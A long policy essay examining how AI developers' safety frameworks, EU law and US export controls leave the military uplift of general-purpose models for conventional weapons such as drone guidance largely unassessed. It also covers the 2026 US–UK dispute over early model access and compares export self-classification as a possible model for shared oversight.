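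The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. One covers known chemical and biological weapons that people with basic technical training might make, and another covers new ones that a well-funded team might develop. A third covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them.

The remaining threshold comes closest to military uplift. It covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress might upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples include weapons development, energy, robotics and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, because that field probably suits current models best, is easier to assess and could speed up progress in all the others.

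Those are sensible reasons for starting with AI research, but weapons development remains a named danger without a test. The threshold for AI research is also very high. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress. A similar threshold for weapons would concern the pace of a whole field, so helping one engineer write a guidance program in four weeks instead of twelve would fall far short of it.

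OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to harm, and the capability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

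Drone guidance would meet some of these criteria, since testers could measure it and deaths are irreversible. It would probably fail on severity, because one better drone doesn't kill thousands of people. It might also fail on novelty, because Azerbaijan was already using guided loitering munitions (armed drones that circle an area and dive on a target) in its 2020 war with Armenia. But OpenAI also treats an outcome as new if a particular actor couldn't previously have achieved it at that scale or cost, or at all. A cartel learning to build jam-resistant drones by the thousand might therefore qualify.

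OpenAI also lists dangers it studies but doesn't yet track, including nuclear and radiological threats. Conventional weapons aren't on that list either.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, sets a much lower bar for harm. The bar is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A drone that hit a crowded market could kill that many people, but the framework leaves out conventional weapons because its four categories are hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

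OpenAI's categories may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The rewrite was a response to the hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra model, so it may well leave the treatment of conventional weapons unchanged. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, still applied the existing thresholds.

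Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. Google promises to keep assessing whether to add other dangers. For now, it treats a model that reaches none of the thresholds as acceptably safe, reasoning that such a model shouldn't be able to contribute much to severe harm. That inference works only for the dangers Google has tested, so a model that was poor at biology and hacking but excellent at drone guidance would pass.

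Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The framework xAI published in August 2025 covers mostly the same risks.

| Company | Dangers with thresholds or tests | Conventional weapons, targeting or battlefield planning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Names weapons development but doesn't yet test it |
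| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | No threshold |
| Google | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | No threshold |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons; hacking; loss of control | No threshold |
| xAI (2025) | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; loss of control | No threshold |

Developers also publish system cards, which report the safety tests they ran on a new model and tend to follow the frameworks. The preparedness tests in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* cover the same three dangers as Meta's framework. Many system cards also include refusal tests, which count how often the model declines prompts about explosives or other weapons. These tests show whether a model will help, but not how useful its help would be. A developer may have tested military tasks privately for a government customer,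 but outsiders can't rely on that.

The companies could add a category if they found evidence of a new danger, but few have committed to searching for one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and the median overall score was 18 per cent.

### The argument that conventional uses are neglected

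Khlaaf and colleagues predicted much of this in 2024. They think the focus on weapons of mass destruction also shaped the tools that governments chose. Officials worried that larger models would teach people to make such weapons, so they set reporting requirements based on the computing power used in training and debated limits on publishing model weights. But neither measure would do much to stop an army from making a targeting tool by training an existing model further on military data or building a small model for that purpose.

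Contractors were already marketing AI for military use. Khlaaf and colleagues cite Primer Technologies, which advertised software that would automatically write targeting reports from public sources, and Scale AI, which offered US Special Operations Command an "AI ammo-factory". They also worry that an army could use the personal data in commercial models to identify and track people. They propose removing that data from training and perhaps keeping military AI separate from commercial models altogether.

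President Trump revoked the reporting requirements in January 2025, so that part of the criticism is out of date. The developers' current thresholds support the rest. The critics' remedies suit surveillance and the targeting of individuals better than weapons design, because writing a guidance program takes knowledge of geometry and sensor errors, and removing that knowledge from a model's training would ruin the model for civilian engineers.

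### What the European Union excludes

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as the guidance software inside an armed drone. The Act justifies this on the grounds that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force.

The EU's AI Act excludes exclusively military systems, but it still covers general-purpose models, because their developers sell them for every purpose. The developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice from July 2025 describes how. The code names four such risks, the same four categories as in OpenAI's governance framework. Signatories must also look for others, including threats to public security. A developer could conclude that help with conventional weapons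 is one of these other risks, but the code does not require it to. Meta declined to sign the code.

EU law excludes the weapon because it is military, and the code doesn't specifically mention the model's help with the weapon. Under a correct reading of both documents, nobody could be responsible for assessing how much the model helped.

### How far US export law reaches a hosted model

In the United States, the Commerce Department controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, and the State Department controls exports of weapons. Under the Commerce rules, an export means sending an item out of the country or releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside it.

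A hosted model stays on the developer's servers while customers use it over the internet. Since 2009 Commerce has advised cloud companies that letting a foreign customer use computing power remotely isn't in itself an export. But the model's answer does leave the country, and if it contains code or technical information, it could itself be an export. The developer would then have to work out which control list, if any, covers it.

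Export controls exempt published information, including textbooks, free autopilot software and models whose weights anyone may download. Since 2020, Commerce has made an exception for one conventional weapon, the gun, by controlling computer files that let a machine make one even after someone posts them online. It could in principle write a similar exception for guidance software, but distinguishing a munition's navigation code from a survey drone's would be much harder.

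In January 2025 the Commerce Department tried to control models directly with a rule that restricted the export of trained weights, but within four months it announced that it would rescind the rule. Gupta and Reddie note that the department cited burdens on industry and diplomacy but did not discuss which weapons uses the rule was meant to prevent. They blame the lack of a settled American definition of AI weaponisation, which left officials with no standard of evidence to meet before abandoning the rule. The rule would not have covered the engineer anyway, because it restricted the export of a model's weights and she needs only its answers.

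Other rules depend on the buyer's purpose. A seller needs a licence if it knows an item is for military use in certain countries, including China and Russia, though for China the rule covers only listed items. Another rule applies to drones and missiles that can fly at least 300 kilometres and are being developed in countries that worry American officials. The Commerce Department also restricts the services Americans can provide to support some of those programmes, so a developer might break that rule without exporting anything.

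Under these rules, a seller "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. Commerce warns companies not to avoid bad news deliberately. But under its guidance, exporters have "no affirmative duty" to check what customers tell them unless there are warning signs.

Under State Department rules, an American who helps a foreigner design a listed weapon is providing a "defense service" and needs approval, wherever the foreigner lives. A consultant in Ohio who tuned a foreign munition's guidance would clearly need approval. It is unsettled whether a company provides such a service when its model automatically answers a stranger. The department also exempts general engineering principles that schools commonly teach, which make up much of what a model would explain.

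The government can act faster than these rules suggest. In June 2026 Commerce stopped access to two of Anthropic's hosted models within hours. But it acted against particular models over a known flaw and gave no one a continuing duty to look for weapons work in customers' conversations.

### One engineer and one loitering munition

Suppose an engineer works for a small weapons company in a country friendly to the United States. The company's loitering munition has a range of 40 kilometres and drifts off course when the enemy jams the satellite signal. She buys an ordinary subscription to an American model and uses it to write better guidance software.

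| Step | Who must look | Who may look | Who need not look |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests the model before release | The developer, for the dangers in its framework | The developer or a government tester, for drone guidance | Everyone, for drone guidance |
| She opens an account | The developer, for sanctioned people and places | The developer, for her employer and line of work | Any government |
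| She asks how to navigate without a satellite signal | Nobody, unless there are warning signs | The developer, by monitoring; an intelligence agency, if she is already a target | Export officials |
| The model writes code for her | The developer, if the code needs a licence | Export officials, if they learn of it | Her own government |
| She uploads a file describing the warhead | The developer, once it notices | Export officials, if the developer tells them | Any outside assessor |
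| Her company sells the munition | Her government, under its arms export rules | The United States, through intelligence or captured weapons | The model's developer |

Her account would pass the sanctions check. If the model were Claude, she would also have agreed not to use it for weapons guidance software, but nobody would have verified that she meant it. Her first questions are about accelerometers, air pressure and camera images, and a pipeline inspector would ask the same ones.

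The fourth step is the oddest legally. If the code counts as controlled technical data, the developer needs a licence, and the State Department can impose civil penalties even if the developer didn't know it was breaking the rules. But a developer can't apply for a licence to help with a weapon it doesn't know about, and the law doesn't require it to find out what the code is for.

The warhead file changes that, if a person or a program reads it. A developer whose software flagged the file would have a warning sign and would have to settle the question before continuing. It could also close her account or tell the government. No general rule would require it to report her, because the reporting duties in California's law concern catastrophic incidents. If its software looked only for biological weapons and hacking, it would miss the file.

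Before a company exports a munition, its government checks the warhead, the range, the buyer and the destination. It has no reason to ask who wrote the guidance code or how long that took.

Small changes to the story could bring in more rules, though none of them depends on uplift. The military end-use rule might apply if she worked in China, and the missile rule might apply, depending on the country, if the munition flew 400 kilometres instead of 40. If she instead downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on her own computer, there would be no account, no monitoring and no chance for the developer to notice the warhead file.

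### Why each side expects the other to act

The developer has a reasonable excuse for not measuring military uplift. Governments are responsible for weapons, and they already license them and know what armies can do. The developer has also banned this use in its terms, so it can treat any remaining problem as one of enforcement.

An export official has an equally reasonable excuse for not assessing military uplift. The law puts the burden on the exporter, the exporter has published a ban on weapons work, and only the exporter can see users' conversations with the model. The official may also have read that the leading companies test extensively for dangerous capabilities, and may not have noticed that those tests leave out many military uses.

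If developers and states told each other which risks they expected the other to assess, those expectations would do no harm. OpenAI does this for nuclear weapons, explaining that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting and promising to work with national security officials to assess the risk. Neither OpenAI nor the other four companies has published a similar arrangement for conventional weapons, and no American agency has announced that it is assessing that risk.

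Defence ministries have another reason to overlook the question, which is that they buy AI models themselves. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a Biden-era paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, observed that the Pentagon had concentrated on adopting commercial AI and had paid less attention to how rules for the civilian market would affect its suppliers. An office that evaluates models to buy them will learn how well they work for its own soldiers, but it won't necessarily ask how much the same subscription helps an arms maker abroad.

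### The case that the gap is small

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that the frameworks and controls miss little. Armies improve their drones mainly through factories, money and combat experience. Ukraine built more than a million drones in 2024, largely from commercial parts, and its military relies heavily on very small AI models. Gupta and Reddie also describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to recognise the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. A military that can train specialised software on such a dataset has less need for a chatbot.

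Ordinary software is a similar case. According to CSIS, Linux-derived systems run on US Army smartphones, Navy warships and the Space Force's missile-warning satellites. Free software has surely given the world's armies a great deal of uplift, and nobody asks its programmers to measure that uplift. On this view, a model that helps with guidance code is another useful tool, and safety teams should save their limited time for weapons that could kill millions.

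The sceptic can add that arms control covers things a model can't supply. The engineer still needs explosives, motors, sensors and a test range, and most governments license trade in these. Her own state also has to approve the sale of the finished weapon.

The argument about small models is weaker than it looks, because the engineer may still need a very capable assistant to write a small program. The comparison with Linux is better, but everyone got the same tool with Linux, whereas an AI developer can choose whom to refuse.

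Arms controls on parts have also worked badly, and investigators have repeatedly found American chips in the Iranian-designed drones that Russia fires at Ukraine. If states can't keep track of a physical chip with a serial number, they are unlikely to do better with a page of code. The licensing argument also depends on the engineer's government objecting to her work, but that government may be her main customer.

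The sceptic is probably right about a competent engineer working on a single munition. No one knows whether the same holds for a whole industry, or for groups that could never have hired such an engineer, because the available studies of uplift cover biology, chemistry and hacking.

### What would show that the gap matters

A trial could test the sceptic's claim. Sixty teams of engineers, all with textbooks, free autopilot software and internet search, would have eight weeks to write guidance software that keeps a vehicle within a set distance of its course under jamming. Twenty teams would have no model, twenty the best free open-weight model, and twenty a leading hosted model.

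The trial needs a group using the free model to show how much uplift the developer could prevent. Suppose that, with twenty teams in each group, 3 succeed without a model, 9 with the free one and 15 with the hosted one. The hosted model's uplift is 60 percentage points, but teams could get 30 of those from the free model, so the developer could remove at most the other 30 by refusing. That would be a serious gap and a good reason for developers to add a threshold, but with groups this small, someone would have to repeat the trial to rule out luck.

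If 14 teams succeeded with the free model instead, the hosted model's uplift would still be 60 points, but that would be only 5 more than the free model's. Developers' thresholds would then achieve little, and states would have to rely on controls on motors, explosives and sensors. If all three groups did about equally well, the sceptic would be right and nobody would need to act.

The trial should also include less experienced teams, because the sceptic's evidence comes mostly from armies that already had skilled engineers. A model that did not help those armies could still let an armed group manage without skilled engineers.

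Developers already hold another kind of evidence in their misuse records. Anthropic revised its weapons rules partly because of misuse it had observed, so it must have some idea of how often people ask for this kind of help. If developers published how many accounts they had closed for work on guidance or targeting, and how far those users had got, outsiders could tell whether the engineer in this case is unusual. A low count would be reassuring only if the companies had been looking for such work, and their software may screen mainly for the dangers covered by their frameworks.

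## When several states have a claim on one model

A trial could measure how much a hosted model adds to the engineer's guidance software, but governments would still disagree about whether that was too much. Her defence ministry would want the munition to protect its soldiers, while the ministry across the border would worry that it may have to shoot it down. The American government, which has legal power over the model's developer, may be friendly with both countries. Greece and Turkey, for example, are both in NATO but have quarrelled over the Aegean for decades, and Turkey is a major exporter of armed drones.

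Competing claims on one model complicate the case for letting states judge its military uplift. The best argument for that view is that American voters choose the president who commands the American armed forces. But if he decides what a Turkish engineer may do with an American model, he affects Greek security without answering to Greek voters.

In 2026 a disagreement of this kind became public between the United States and Britain, over models that are good at hacking.

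### How Britain lost early access and regained it

Britain has no major AI developer, but its AI Security Institute tests leading models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations that had early access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a transcript of the debate.

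By then nobody in Britain could use either model, because of the US export controls of 12 June. The Commerce Department's directive covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic suspended access for every customer because separating foreigners from Americans would have been difficult.

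Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only, and for the first time it left the institute out of its testing before release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* quotes a letter in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, explained this to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee. De Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

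On 24 September Politico reported that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. A senior official said the reason was that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. It isn't clear whether the same policy explains the decision on Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, because Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

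The White House had only made a request, but Anthropic had received an export directive in June and was still in court with the Pentagon. A company in that position would think hard before refusing.

The restriction didn't last long. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that the administration had dropped the request. The same day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, according to The Indian Express, and Google wasn't one of the two companies in the reported request. The institute provided better evidence that access had returned on 1 December, when it published results for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

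Britain, which has more to offer Washington than most countries do, got its access back by persuasion. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan lobbied for the change and gave some of the credit to a recent meeting of ministers and technology executives with King Charles. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

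### The same head start, wanted by both governments

The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official quoted by Politico didn't claim that British testers were dangerous. Britain wanted the models to secure its own systems. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports Narayan's claim that two government pilots had used leading models to find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses, and that a government monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

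These figures allow a rough estimate of the harm a delay does. Suppose hostile hackers obtain a comparable model 60 days after American agencies first get it, perhaps by stealing it, and that finding the weaknesses takes no time. If British officials receive the model on day 20, they finish their repairs by day 28, well before the hackers have theirs. If they receive it on day 55, they finish on day 63 and leave their systems exposed for three days. At the old pace they would finish on day 105, after 45 days of exposure. On these assumptions a delay of about three weeks, like the one in autumn, does little harm, but an indefinite one could do a great deal.

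iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* describes an open letter to the Commerce Department in which security specialists argued that the June export controls mostly hurt defenders. They accepted that the models could find software weaknesses and write working attacks, but argued that other models could too. According to NL Times, members of the European Parliament complained that exclusion from Mythos stopped the EU from assessing its own weaknesses. MLex reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency has since received access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

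Allies can settle this kind of disagreement fairly easily, because a British hospital that repairs its software threatens nobody. Disagreements over better drone guidance are harder, because a munition that resists jamming is as useful for attacking a neighbour as for stopping an invasion. A neighbouring ally may therefore object no matter how quickly it gets the same model.

### What Chinese documents show

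China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies whose public services could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures don't apply to organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they seem to leave out the military's internal systems. The Data Security Law of 2021 leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. On paper, the military therefore judges its own systems. How it decides what counts as too much uplift, or whether it measures uplift at all, isn't public.

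The developer's role in this is also unclear. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a risk framework in 2025 that covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control, much like the American frameworks. A national standards committee went slightly further in 2024, warning that AI could help non-experts design missiles as well as weapons of mass destruction, but its framework is guidance and sets no threshold.

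Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Its contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, among others, and from several foreign institutions. The report recognises that military uses of frontier AI bring risks and are an important part of AI safety governance, but it leaves out military settings "in keeping with" its research focus.

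That omission affects their recommendations. They want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release and set thresholds in advance where harm may be widespread and hard to reverse. Much military uplift would fit that description. They also assess how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, and find that fewer than 30 per cent have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Because of the report's scope, those results do not cover any country's armed forces.

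Chinese scholars write about military AI. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) argues that by buying from eight companies at once, the Pentagon weakens each one's power to enforce its own limits. It recommends tiered rules that neither the company nor the military can change at will, with review beforehand and records that investigators can check afterwards. The same reform would make sense for China's army, but the paper is about the United States.

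### Llama and the People's Liberation Army

An American company's usage policy once applied, at least in theory, to Chinese military researchers. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper that six Chinese researchers had published that June. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had taken an early version of Llama, a model whose weights Meta had published, and trained it further on military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool meant to process intelligence and answer commanders' questions.

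Meta's terms prohibited military use and espionage. The company called the PLA's use unauthorised, but it could do little else once the weights were public.

The case is much weaker as evidence of uplift. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT beat some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't say how they had measured this or whether the army had adopted the tool. A Meta executive doubted that training on only 100,000 dialogue records could have added much. The researchers could have started from another open model instead of Llama, so Meta's share of any uplift was probably small.

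Within days, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Until then, its ban on military use had mainly restrained customers who were willing to follow it.

Since then Chinese companies have nearly caught up, so the PLA needs an American model much less. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face and that Singapore's national programme builds on it. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

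Chinese developers have also loosened their terms. DeepSeek's licence for its early models banned military use, but in January 2025 the company released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no such limit. Later that year, Reuters reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's software. Usage policies for open weights never bound the PLA in practice, even when they banned military use.

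### If the home state decides

The June directive shows what happens when the government of the developer's country decides. That government has power over the company, so it can act within hours, without first negotiating with ten other governments. Someone who believes that American models are a national asset will find this natural.

However, the home state controls only its own developers. If open models follow four to seven months behind, an American restriction on hacking ability delays the spread of that ability by about that long. It also gives other countries a reason to depend less on American models. RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK plans to build a British frontier model. Yoo (2026) reports in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that delegates from national AI safety institutes, meeting in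 Seoul, asked for earlier access to US information before Washington imposes such restrictions. If enough foreign customers move to Chinese models or ones built in their own countries, American restrictions will affect fewer users abroad.

Under this arrangement, the developer mainly carries out the order, which includes working out who is a foreigner. Anthropic couldn't do that quickly enough to keep its American customers. The developer also decides everything the home state hasn't addressed. No American order covers an engineer from a friendly country who works on drone guidance, so for now the company would decide her case under its usage policy, and her neighbour would have to complain to the company.

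### If each state decides for its own territory

The EU's AI Office can already demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them under published law, although that law does not cover exclusively military systems. Narayan told reporters that Britain would go further than its allies where public safety required it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

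TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee they would act on warnings from MI5, MI6, GCHQ or the AI Security Institute. Anthropic's representative said it would withdraw a model if one of these bodies gave convincing evidence that the model was dangerous. Anthropic would still judge whether the evidence was convincing, and an intelligence agency might have to reveal secrets to convince it. OpenAI's representative said it could halt a release or training if it controlled the model, but that it doesn't always have control when another firm hosts the model.

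Territorial power works well for a state's own police, army and public services, but badly against foreign weapons. If Greece banned a model, a Turkish engineer would go on using it. A government also can't use control of its own territory to obtain a model that a company keeps in the United States, as Britain found in September. The EU has more leverage because few companies want to lose its market, but most countries don't have a market that size.

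Developers would keep a great deal of power under this arrangement. If Greece asked an American company to refuse the engineer and Turkey asked it to serve her, the company would have to choose between two elected governments. Leamer and Rutter object to companies making decisions about war that belong to voters, and this arrangement would give companies another such decision to make.

### If allies agree on common thresholds

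Allied governments have set common limits before. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export agreement from 1987, are strictest about missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Range and payload can be measured without knowing who will fire the missile, but uplift depends on who uses the model. Suppose allies agree to restrict any model that adds more than 20 percentage points to a hostile group's chance of building a jam-resistant drone. One ally worries about a militia whose chance the model would raise from 10 to 35 per cent, and another about an army whose chance it would raise from 60 to 70. Under the same rule, the first ally would restrict the model and the second wouldn't.

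They would also need a shared list of adversaries. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains (Anews, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). The declaration covers areas such as energy, transport and digital platforms, but its announced aims don't include a common threshold for what models may do. The signatories include Israel and Qatar. In September 2025 Israel bombed Qatar's capital in an attempt to kill Hamas leaders, so the two would struggle to agree on whose military uplift to prevent.

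Political differences make a wider agreement even less likely. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for one set of global principles and standards, but Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

It looks more achievable for governments to share measurements while each keeps its own threshold. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network, and that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours. Few countries could afford to keep replacing tests like that. The United States has the models, but its testers are less well funded than Britain's, so both countries have a reason to share.

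A shared standard would also benefit developers, because they could submit a model to one set of tests instead of a different set for every ally. RUSI argues that it would also help them resist pressure from a single government. Developers would still decide about uses below each country's threshold and about any weapons the allies had left out. These would probably include conventional weapons, since allies often sell them to one another's rivals.

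## Exporter self-classification as a model for shared judgement

Even if allies share their measurements, somebody still has to test every new model, and few governments have the staff. US export law deals with a similar shortage by giving the first judgement to the seller. Under this practice, called self-classification, the government writes lists of goods that may need a licence, and each company works out whether its own product is on one of them. A company that gets this wrong and ships without a necessary licence has broken the law, even if no official ever looked at the product. Developers and governments might be able to divide the judgement of military uplift in a similar way.

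### Two lists, read in order

The State Department keeps the US Munitions List, part of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). That list covers weapons and other military equipment, known in the rules as defence articles. The Commerce Department keeps the Commerce Control List, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). That list covers dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses, and some less sensitive military items.

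A company has to read the Munitions List first, because Commerce's rules don't apply to anything on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Order of Review*, from the Commerce office that runs export controls, gives the steps for everything else:

1. The company picks the likely category on the Commerce list, such as electronics or sensors.
2. It picks a product group within the category: equipment, test and production tools, materials, software or technology.
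3. It checks the "600 series" and a similar set of entries for spacecraft. These describe items that the government moved over from the Munitions List, and they override all other entries.
4. It checks the catch-all paragraphs in those entries, which cover unnamed parts that someone specially designed for such items.
5. It reads the remaining entries in the product group one by one.
6. If nothing matches, it labels the product EAR99.

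Most ordinary goods are classified as EAR99 and usually need no licence, though the buyer, destination or purpose can still make one necessary.

Many entries on the Munitions List use numerical thresholds. Under the list in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a navigation system is a defence article if it typically drifts less than 0.28 nautical miles (about 520 metres) in an hour without outside help in fixing its position, whoever the buyer is. Under the eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, a product's intended use after export can't by itself decide whether it belongs on the list. Developers' usage policies depend much more on purpose.

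### What "specially designed" means

Numbers can't describe every part of a tank, so some entries cover whatever a company "specially designed" for a military item. The State Department's definition, in the eCFR's *Specially designed*, starts with a very broad test. A product meets it if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance an entry describes. A part, accessory or piece of software also meets it if it is for use in or with a defence article.

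That would cover every screw in the tank, so the definition excludes screws, springs and other common hardware, as well as any part that the State Department has already ruled falls under the Commerce Department. It also excludes any part that matches one already in production for a product that isn't on the Munitions List. Parts that a company developed for both military and civilian products, or for general use with no particular product in mind, are excluded too.

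A company that relies on either of those last two exclusions has to prove its claim with documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. Here too, awareness that a military use is highly probable counts as knowledge.

### One thermal camera from start to finish

Suppose a small company makes a handheld thermal camera that shows builders where a house is losing heat. The camera contains an infrared focal plane array, a grid of tiny heat detectors, and records 30 frames a second.

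The company begins with the Munitions List, where Category XII covers imaging equipment. It has to rule out several entries:

- An infrared weapon sight is a defence article if its maker specially designed it to mount on a weapon or survive recoil. The camera has no mount and no aiming mark.
- A mobile reconnaissance system is one if it can recognise a tank-sized target in real time from more than 3 kilometres away. This camera might manage a few hundred metres.
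- The list covers imaging systems still in development with Pentagon money, unless the contract says they are for civilian use as well. The company paid for the work itself.
- A handheld viewer with an infrared array is a defence article if its maker specially designed it for a military end user. The company has a marketing plan and early contracts showing that it designed the camera for builders and fire brigades.

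The company can therefore turn to the Commerce list and check the equipment group in the category for sensors and lasers. None of the 600-series entries fits, although one covers military imaging equipment. Among the ordinary entries, 6A003 covers cameras with this kind of sensor, so the company stops searching there and needs a licence for many countries. If it had limited the camera to nine frames a second, a less strict entry, 6A993, would have applied. The rubber carrying case is EAR99.

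If an army then orders 200 of the finished cameras, the classification stays the same, though separate rules on military buyers may require a licence for certain countries. If the company adds a rifle mount and an aiming mark and strengthens the housing against recoil, it has designed a weapon sight and must go to the State Department.

The sensor unit inside the camera can be harder to classify. If a manufacturer of rifle sights bought that unit alone and built it into a sight, it would be a part for use in a defence article, which meets the broad test. The company that developed the unit could still sell it under Commerce's rules if it could prove from its old papers that it had developed the unit for builders' cameras as well. A rival with an identical unit and no papers might have to treat it as a defence article.

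### Asking the government for a ruling

If "doubt exists" about whether the Munitions List covers a product, the company may ask the State Department to decide through a procedure called commodity jurisdiction, according to the eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction*. The company submits the product's specifications and design history. State consults the Pentagon and Commerce, then considers the product's form, function, performance and history.

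The eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* calls for a preliminary response within 10 working days. A company with no final answer after 45 days can ask officials to expedite its request. It can appeal a ruling to a deputy assistant secretary, who has 30 days to reply, and then to an assistant secretary. A ruling settles only which department's rules apply and is "not a license or approval to export", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commodity Jurisdiction* page.

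The State Department's *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026) estimates that companies file about 300 requests a year and spend about four hours on each. The department generally accepts requests only from the manufacturer or its representatives, because the manufacturer is "normally best positioned" to describe the product's development and sales. Members of the public had asked to use the form to report products they believed were leaving the country illegally. The department told them to send confidential tips instead, and it doesn't tell people what it did about their tips.

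Companies can also ask Commerce which entry on its list fits a product. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes in *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* that this is a common task at the bureau and that automating it could free staff to process licences faster. Although most exporters classify their own goods, doubtful cases still take up a lot of officials' time.

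### Lighter and heavier rules for encryption

The export rules for encryption software, in section 740.17 of the Commerce Department's regulations, resemble what a system for AI models might look like. Governments worry about encryption because it hides an enemy's messages, but banks and phones need it. Until 2010, a company often had to submit a product for technical review and wait 30 days before exporting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) replaced most of those reviews with self-classification and a yearly report.

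| Type of product | Who classifies it | When the company may export | What it reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many ordinary products with standard encryption | The company | At once | A list of products, once a year |
| Network infrastructure, unpublished source code, products customised for government customers | The bureau, after a request | 30 days after the request, or at once to listed countries | Sales, twice a year |
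| Some components and specialised tools, such as certain chips and forensic software | The bureau, after a request | The same | Sales, for a few of them |

The yearly report contains little more than each product's name, model number, maker and classification. Companies send it to the bureau and to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency (NSA) has its headquarters. They list each product only once, in the report for the year they classified it. The report needs no approval and mainly helps officials decide which companies to question.

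For the more sensitive products, the 2019 Code of Federal Regulations requires a company to wait only 30 days after submitting the request before it exports. Officials who take longer lose the chance to review the product before it goes abroad, which gives them a reason to hurry. The State Department's procedure lacks this incentive, since 45 days without an answer only entitles a company to ask again.

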